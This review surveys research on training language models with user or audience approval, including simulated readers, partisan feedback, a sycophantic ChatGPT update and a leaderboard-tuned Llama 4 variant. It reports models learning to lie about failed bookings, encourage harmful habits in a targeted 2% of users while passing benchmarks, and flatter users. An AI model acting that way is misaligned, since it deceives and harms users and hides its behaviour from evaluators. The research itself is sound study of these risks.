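*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested how well language models predict real readers' choices. It used experiments in which the news site Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. When asked which of two headlines it would click on, Qwen3-8B picked the more popular one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click data from earlier experiments, it did so 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.1% without this training.

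Without training on clicks, Qwen3-8B also erred systematically by favouring headlines phrased as questions, even though questions reduced clicks. A model trained to please simulated readers could therefore learn habits that real readers dislike. El and Zou used a different model to simulate their audience, so these accuracy figures don't apply directly to that model.

A simulated audience may also favour divisive text. *Polarization by Default* (2026) reports that language models asked to recommend posts from Twitter/X, Reddit and Bluesky chose posts that were more polarised than the pool they came from, even when the prompt was neutral. Some of the populism in El and Zou's results could therefore reflect a bias in GPT-4o mini rather than voters' preferences.

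Real readers might also penalise invented facts more heavily than the characters did. The characters saw the two competing messages but not the source. El and Zou acknowledge that human users could draw on outside knowledge, and propose repeating the work with real human feedback.

### Evidence from real people's reactions

The closest experiments with real people each cover only part of what El and Zou studied. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The model tried to persuade each participant of a political position, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation.

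The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. Llama models then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive but reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 points.

A simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion and raised accuracy by 4.89 points. This is closer to El and Zou's method of imitating winning messages, so training on such messages doesn't necessarily produce the higher success and lower accuracy they found.

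The loss of accuracy may have been a side effect of making more claims. The reward model chose replies that contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive, so people in this experiment weren't rewarding falsehood itself.

The feedback came from individuals in separate conversations, not from an audience judging one message. It also measured whether people changed their minds, and people can approve of a reply that doesn't persuade them. The researchers told each model which position to defend, so the experiment couldn't measure shifts in the model's own opinions.

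Clicks on headlines are closer to audience feedback. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes models trained on 23,437 headlines that a publisher had tested on readers. Sudhir, one of the paper's authors, says in a presentation that ordinary training on the winning headlines produced clickbait. The researchers then guided training with explanations of why some headlines did better. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary training 31.5%. The margin is small, but the result fits the Twitter finding that people often click on things they don't want more of.

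Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the most-liked 10% of comments about climate videos and another on randomly chosen comments, a control that El and Zou lacked. They used the likes on similar existing comments to estimate how many likes each copy's comments would attract, so no new readers judged the output. They also trained a model to deny climate change, but they deliberately chose denialist comments for it, so the experiment can't show whether selecting comments only by likes leads to denial.

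Meta's AdLlama got more clicks from real people, but Jiang and colleagues focused on clicks and the number of ad versions that advertisers created, not on whether the ads became more misleading.

### Separate audiences for copies of one model

El and Zou trained each model for one audience. Törnberg and colleagues instead asked what happens when models learn from different audiences. The models could polarise even if none became extreme. For example, one might support rent caps while another opposed them.

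Törnberg and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers broken down by party. They selected 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and had the starting model write eight answers to each. The model had to choose one of the survey's options in each answer.

They then created 50 artificial users per question. In one version, each user had a 90% chance of being a Democrat and a 10% chance of being a Republican, and in the other these odds were reversed. Each user preferred the answer most popular with their party and rejected the least popular one. The researchers turned these choices into preference pairs and used DPO to train one copy of the model on each version.

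This procedure exaggerates the differences between the two audiences. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a rent cap. Support would then be about 53% in a real audience that was 90% Democratic and about 33% in one that was 90% Republican. In the experiment, every artificial Democrat prefers the cap and every artificial Republican opposes it, so support is about 90% in one audience and 10% in the other, a gap of 80 points instead of 20. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test rather than an estimate of how divided real users are.

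After training, both copies answered 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed widely. The researchers did this five times for each of three models. On average, the two copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. In all 15 runs, the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave answers more popular among Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the other copy's answers.

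The consistent direction is stronger evidence than the percentages. The researchers didn't train pairs of models on audiences with the same political mix, so they can't say how often two copies would disagree from randomness in training alone. Weaker training also produced a smaller effect. With a lower learning rate and half as many passes through the data, Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and Mistral copies on 3.8%.

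### Whether the difference spreads to other issues

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether a model shifts on politics more generally or only learns the partisan answers to particular questions. They removed an entire area from the training data and then asked questions only from that area. They did this separately for economic policy, foreign policy, government and media, and culture and immigration.

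Copies of Qwen still disagreed on 39.8% of questions from the excluded areas, or 33.7% when the researchers worded the instructions differently. Their answers also kept most of the partisan tilt found in models trained on all four areas. Feedback about immigration could therefore change a model's answers about taxes, even though nobody had rated those answers.

The other models showed less transfer. Mistral's answers shifted reliably along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS copies often disagreed, but the direction of the disagreement varied with the topic and the wording of the instructions. Some of these tests were small, with only eight questions on foreign policy.

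### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to test how the amount of feedback affects divergence. The copies disagreed on 20.6% of new questions with 10 artificial users per question, 26.9% with 20, and 32.9% with 50. Additional users mostly repeated the same choices, which gave the model more training in the same direction, but the audiences' views didn't become more extreme.

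The researchers then kept 20 users per question but replaced some of them with users drawn from the whole survey population. The copies became steadily more alike:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row comes from a single training run with one small model. Both experiments included a test with 20 users and no pooling, and the results were 26.9% and 31.9%, although the reported settings differed only in the random seed. A five-point difference could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger.

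The result is also close to what one would expect, since two copies of a model that receive feedback from the same population should become similar. The remaining 3.8% may reflect random differences in the users drawn. Pooling prevented polarisation between the copies, but the test measures only the distance between them, so it doesn't show that pooling made either one moderate. Both could have settled on a compromise, or both could have adopted the majority's view and left out everyone else's.

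### When the model can see the user's party

Pooling has a different effect if the training data indicates who is giving the feedback. In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, but stated the user's party in every prompt. The model could then learn to give users from each party the answers they preferred.

Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of new questions, depending on the prompt format. Qwen did so on only 3–4%, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. These figures were measured after training, so they may include some tendency to adapt that the models already had.

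Mistral, at least, still gave different users different answers after training with a balanced pool of judges. This fits the earlier example of 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users who each want agreement. Mistral had also shown the least divergence between copies, while Qwen had shown the most. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that a model may shift less toward one party overall if it adapts to individual users. This remains a hypothesis because there was only one training run per model.

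### A simulation of users choosing between models

Training on separate audiences matters more if people choose chatbots along political lines. Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose which to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers. Seventy-one percent returned to a model they had preferred before.

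The researchers then simulated a market with 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The users came from two groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4, while the models all started near zero. At each step, users tended to choose a model close to their own views, and each model moved toward the average feedback of its users:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

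Here η measures how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is the strength of the pull back toward the centre. The main simulation used η = 0.05, which is within the range implied by the stronger training experiments, and λ = 0.01.

Small initial differences between the models grew. A model that started slightly to the left attracted more left-leaning users, whose feedback moved it further left. The models' final positions correlated with their starting positions at 0.974, so the initial differences largely determined their final order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among models, most of the divergence disappeared, even though users still chose models along political lines. Giving every model the same pooled feedback also suppressed the divergence.

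Differences between models grew only if users were sensitive enough to political differences and models responded strongly enough to feedback relative to the pull toward the centre. The main simulation assumed quite sensitive users. Given two models 0.1 apart, a user whose politics lay to one side of both would choose the closer one about 60% of the time. That matches the larger partisan gap in the human experiment, about 20 percentage points, but only if participants perceived the systems as that close together. If they perceived a larger difference, the same choices would imply less sensitivity. Under plausible assumptions, the experimental results are therefore consistent both with markets where models drift apart and with markets where they don't.

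That 20-point gap is also much smaller than the one in the training experiments. With two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, it would split each model's audience about 60 to 40, compared with 90 to 10 in the experiments.

The simulation can't produce models more extreme than their users, because each model follows an average. If a model's users had an average position of −0.4, it would settle at about −0.33, slightly closer to the centre. Pooled feedback brings the models to the centre because the simulated population is balanced and the rule averages its views. A real reward model might instead favour the majority's position or a widely tolerated compromise, as in the rent cap calculations.

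The proposed cycle depends on users noticing political differences as large as those between the two trained copies and choosing models because of them. This has not been tested, because the human experiment measured choices between existing products with different brands and abilities. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blind test in which people choose between the two copies, which differ only in their political training.

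## Training and testing against one user's approval

Törnberg and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model for each audience, but a single model can also learn to treat its users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment to test how large these differences can become.

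### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a harmful habit or impulse and wanted encouragement to continue.
- **Booking assistance.** The model tried to book a flight, hotel, event or restaurant, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this.
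- **Action advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- **Political questions.** Users asked about an issue in a way that revealed their own views, which were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right.

A second language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the cycle with new conversations. They used a training method that needs only separate thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, not preference pairs, because real users usually react to one reply at a time.

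When every user rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few cycles. It encouraged harmful habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and left out the risks of actions users were considering. It already tended to agree with users about politics, and after training it strongly endorsed even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

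### Why a small minority is enough

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues ran versions of their experiment in which only some therapy users did. The model's input included notes on each user's background, which described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

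Some invented ratings show why. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 10 and sound advice 3, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.16 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8.04 |

The selective policy earns the highest rating however small the minority of susceptible users is. If the model couldn't tell users apart, it would have to treat them all alike, and encouragement would earn the higher rating only if more than 46% of users were susceptible. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to exploit for the same reason.

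A model can learn to target susceptible users from an arbitrary clue. In a version with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, their notes differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

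Selective behaviour can be easy to miss in averages. In the invented example, the selective policy raises the average rating by only 0.14 and gives harmful advice in 2% of conversations. A standard test might find no harmful advice because its prompts don't contain the clue. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on their models. Training often made little difference to the scores, even when all users had been susceptible, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

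### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. These improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar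 risk, that rewarding truthful output can inadvertently teach a model subtler forms of deception.

Han and colleagues later found that their reward model, trained on hearts from real users, sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out such examples barely helped. Although training also included a separate reward for safety, both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the version trained without them. These results show that real users' approval can conflict with safety, but they don't show that the chatbot singled out particular users.

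Individual feedback can also affect people who never gave it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information in its replies to other users. In the 2% experiment, by contrast, the harmful behavior affected only the users who rewarded it.

A model can become more sycophantic without being trained on any user's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge told to prioritise it and another with a judge told to prioritise its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained with the selected values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared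 with 36.9% for those trained with the opposites. With randomly chosen values, the gap went in either direction.

### Telling a finished model about its user

Many chatbots receive notes about the user, or earlier conversations, along with each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models without retraining them. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each designed to lead a model to agree with a claim that was wrong, disputed or impossible to verify. An automated grader counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed it. In validation tests, the grader's verdicts matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

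| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long series of maths and science questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a fictional user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of a different person | Little change |
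| The maths and science questions alone | −1.45 |

The profile had to match the user to have much effect, which suggests that the models used its content. Conversations, however, increased agreement even when they came from another fictional user, so a model may become more agreeable after any personal conversation, even if it learns nothing about the person now asking. The maths and science questions slightly reduced agreement, so the length of the text doesn't explain the increase.

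The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. How users presented their claims made a larger difference than a profile did on average. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed most open to it.

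Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of fictional ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

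| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations, points | Change with a memory profile, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context, but even without context, 41% of its replies did not suggest any fault. For three of the other models, a short memory profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations the researchers had used to produce it. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused part of the increase.

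Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In the Meta study, however, maths and science questions lowered it on average. The studies used different tests and mostly different models, so it is unclear whether the type of text explains the opposite results.

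### Political answers for one user

Jain and colleagues tested whether models adopt a user's politics, which is different from agreeing that the user handled a family argument well. They had two models explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, including taxes and abortion, with and without each student's conversation history. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer reflected their own political views.

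The history made no significant difference unless the model could infer the student's politics, which the researchers tested by asking it to guess and having the student rate the guess's accuracy. Answers were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini, when the guess was very accurate than when the model made none. This is a correlation in a small sample, and students whose politics are easy to guess may differ from others in which answers they find agreeable. The result does suggest that weeks of questions about coursework won't necessarily make a chatbot partisan.

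In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four statements about guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. The statements were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters but didn't name a party. The researchers supplied them in two ways, through the custom instructions in ChatGPT's settings and through its memory of earlier chats. In new conversations, they then asked it eight questions, such as how to improve America.

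All the versions recommended better education, but often for different reasons. ChatGPT emphasised teaching national history and shared values when it had the Republican statements in memory, and social mobility and a functioning democracy when it had the Democratic ones. The answers about climate change hardly differed, and every version supported voter registration.

The researchers also measured how many distinct words each pair of answers shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of Republican answers, one from custom instructions and one from memory, had an average overlap of 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic answers from memory. Most questions had only one answer per version, so the word counts can't separate tailoring from ordinary variation in ChatGPT's wording.

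With the Republican statements in its custom instructions, ChatGPT recommended securing the border to improve both America and the world, although none of the four statements mentioned immigration. It apparently inferred a typical Republican's position. Such tailoring could give a user a more partisan answer than his own views justify. For example, a landlord who opposes rent caps might get a conservative answer on immigration even if he favours open borders.

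### Why a profile is not a reward

Training on a user's approval changes the model itself, whereas a profile changes only its input, so tests with profiles reveal a tendency the model already has. These tests can't show whether that tendency comes from human ratings, from example conversations the model learned to imitate, or from ordinary text in which like-minded people talk to each other. Törnberg and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training when they stated each user's party during training.

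Profile tests are still relevant to individual feedback because they show that models can recognise and use clues about a user. If a chatbot already tends to tell landlords what they want to hear, thumbs-ups from landlords could make it do so more often. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate component for each user.

Their own experiment has the opposite limitation, since they trained on approval but a language model gave it. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the simulated incentives were unrealistic. Real bookings don't always fail, and risky actions don't reliably lead people to rate a chatbot higher.

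The evidence on what real people reward is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the model. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, while the 2025 experiment compared sycophantic replies with ones designed not to be. People may therefore like validation only up to a point.

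If so, training on most real users' approval might produce agreement far less extreme than in the simulations. This is less reassuring about the 2% result, because that requires only a few users who reward harmful replies and some way to recognise them.

### Whether answers become more extreme than the user

A model that matches each user's opinion is only as extreme as that user. The extreme political replies in Williams and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, because the simulated users who received them held extreme views from the start. The replies became more extreme over successive rounds of training, but the experiment doesn't show that they went beyond what the users believed.

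Matching alone also doesn't push a user further over time. Suppose a landlord's opposition to rent caps is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each reply moves him a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position. If the chatbot always matches him, he stays at 6. If it always goes one point further than he does, he moves by 0.2 each time and reaches 8 after ten exchanges. This kind of escalation requires the chatbot to overshoot the user's view, which it might do because it stereotypes him or because he rewards a stronger version of that view.

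His confidence can grow even if the chatbot never overshoots. Suppose he is 60% sure that rent caps cause shortages, and he thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. If he treats each agreement as new evidence, three of them raise his confidence to 75%, 86% and then 92%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement isn't evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often they became at least 99% sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened.

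Tests with actual chatbots have found escalation, mostly outside politics. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users with mental-health vulnerabilities and found that concerning replies increased as conversations continued, most steeply with users showing signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed at low risk, and others worsened and then recovered. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. Because that study focused on delusional spirals, it can't show how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

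*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research showing that models often adopt a user's opinions under sustained pressure.

In the largest experiment with real people, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make choices in 30 kinds of task, including investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their side than against it, yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. An extra-sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a conversation.

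Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even sycophantic replies contain useful information that people hadn't considered. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models didn't change people's attitudes to four divisive political issues, but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, each participant faced ten different decisions, so it can't show what would happen if a landlord discussed rent caps with the same chatbot for months.

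## Two deployed cases: ChatGPT and a public leaderboard

Researchers choose what simulated users like, so simulations can't show what happens when developers use real people's approval as feedback. Two episodes from April 2025 offer some evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Meta took second place on the leaderboard now called Arena with a model that differed from the one it released.

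### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

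OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the honest reply still leads by 0.08 points. At 20%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't give its weights.)

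### Why testing did not stop the release

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

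The user trial was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the same feedback it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Other measures, such as side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, can also favor pleasant replies.

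### Pooled approval from individual users

Each thumbs-up came from the user who received the reply, and OpenAI combined these reactions to train one model for everybody. Each reaction therefore reflected one user's approval rather than a wider audience's. For example, a reply endorsing a landlord's grievance had to please the landlord but not his tenants.

OpenAI's accounts can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model that differed only in that signal, and it reported no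 such comparison.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it described an additional reward introduced by this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the same feedback in another way.

Unlike OpenAI's accounts, Meta's experiment with hearts compares models that differ only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of their chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts, and fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The highest weight produced the 28% rise in hearts, while the middle weight produced a 9.7% rise with a smaller loss of helpfulness. Training for user approval can therefore conflict with other goals, but the experiment doesn't show how much user approval contributed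 to ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people.

### What developers said about user feedback afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which it still considered often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

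In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but Han and colleagues found that short-term approval was correlated with continued use. When the share of a user's first-day messages that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations, and people can keep using a product without being satisfied with it. Still, they suggest that a developer who measures long-term satisfaction by retention could continue to reward a pleasing tone.

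OpenAI also said it would offer several default personalities and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Each user could choose a personality whose style they like, whereas the collective feedback would be about how the model should treat everyone.

Meta's team for social chatbots was more cautious about using reactions as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues tried predicting several kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs-downs and written comments, but used only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions helped them select which of the model's replies it should learn to imitate. They concluded that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

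### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena collects approval in a more controlled way: visitors enter a prompt and compare replies from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names after each vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. By 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

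The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, but scores language models instead of replies. A model scores well if it tends to beat strong opponents. Like ChatGPT's thumbs-ups, the votes each record one user's approval and are then pooled.

For a while, people on Arena's Discord server could vote on videos made from somebody else's prompt, and the site kept a separate video ranking based only on the prompt authors' votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site dropped this distinction in March 2026, when it limited voting to authors. Comparing the two sets of votes would help show how authors and other voters differ, though a preference between two videos is weak evidence about political opinions.

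In March 2026, Arena also began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and it now counts the votes from them. The models in these comparisons receive the earlier conversation, which may reveal more about the voter's beliefs than a single prompt would.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A leaderboard influences models indirectly, by giving developers a reason to train for its voters' preferences. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model held second place on Arena, then called LMArena, but visitors had voted on an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released one. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's replies were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

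Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena doesn't specify in the statement what feedback Meta used, so the case is better evidence of what voters rewarded than of how the model learned to produce it.

The fall from second to 32nd also somewhat overstates the difference between the two versions. The Decoder noted that score gaps between models were often marginal, so a small drop in score can move a model down many places. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said that early problems with running the public model had made its quality uneven, but these probably don't explain its weak performance five months later. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models by votes from users of the company's own chat application. The public Maverick came last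 of 13 models before adjustments for style and joint 12th after them, though most of its competitors were newer.

LMArena changed its rules in response. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers that want a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

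Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and decide which to publish. This favours lucky variants as well as pleasing ones. If ten variants are equally good and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer will appear about 15 points better than it is. Arena limits the effect of luck by marking a score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Fresh votes won't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really do prefer, even if they prefer it for its tone or length.

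### Separating style from the rest of a model's score

Arena tries to measure how much of a model's success comes from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published by the research group that created the leaderboard, added terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. Each z measures how the two replies differ in one feature, such as length, and each g is a coefficient for how strongly that feature affects votes. The calculation estimates all the scores and coefficients together. If long replies tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, and writing at length no longer raises a model's score.

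LMSYS divided the difference in a feature between two replies by the total for both. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by 20 out of 1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 out of 60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled these differences to make the coefficients comparable.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis in each reply and the reply's tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model classified the tone on a five-step scale. The table gives the coefficients from the original version, the expanded version, and a version that left out length and formatting. A positive coefficient means the feature was associated with winning.

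| Feature | Original style control | With emojis and tone | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 | −0.052 |
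| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length matters far more than any other feature. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in very positive tone would raise it to only about 51%. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, so Maverick's emoticons probably helped it less than the length of its replies did.

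Simple win rates make tone look more important. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but they may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Under LMArena's original style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Maverick fell from 2nd to 5th when LMArena adjusted for style. When the adjustment also included tone and emojis, Maverick and Grok-3 ranked lower and Claude 3.7 ranked higher.

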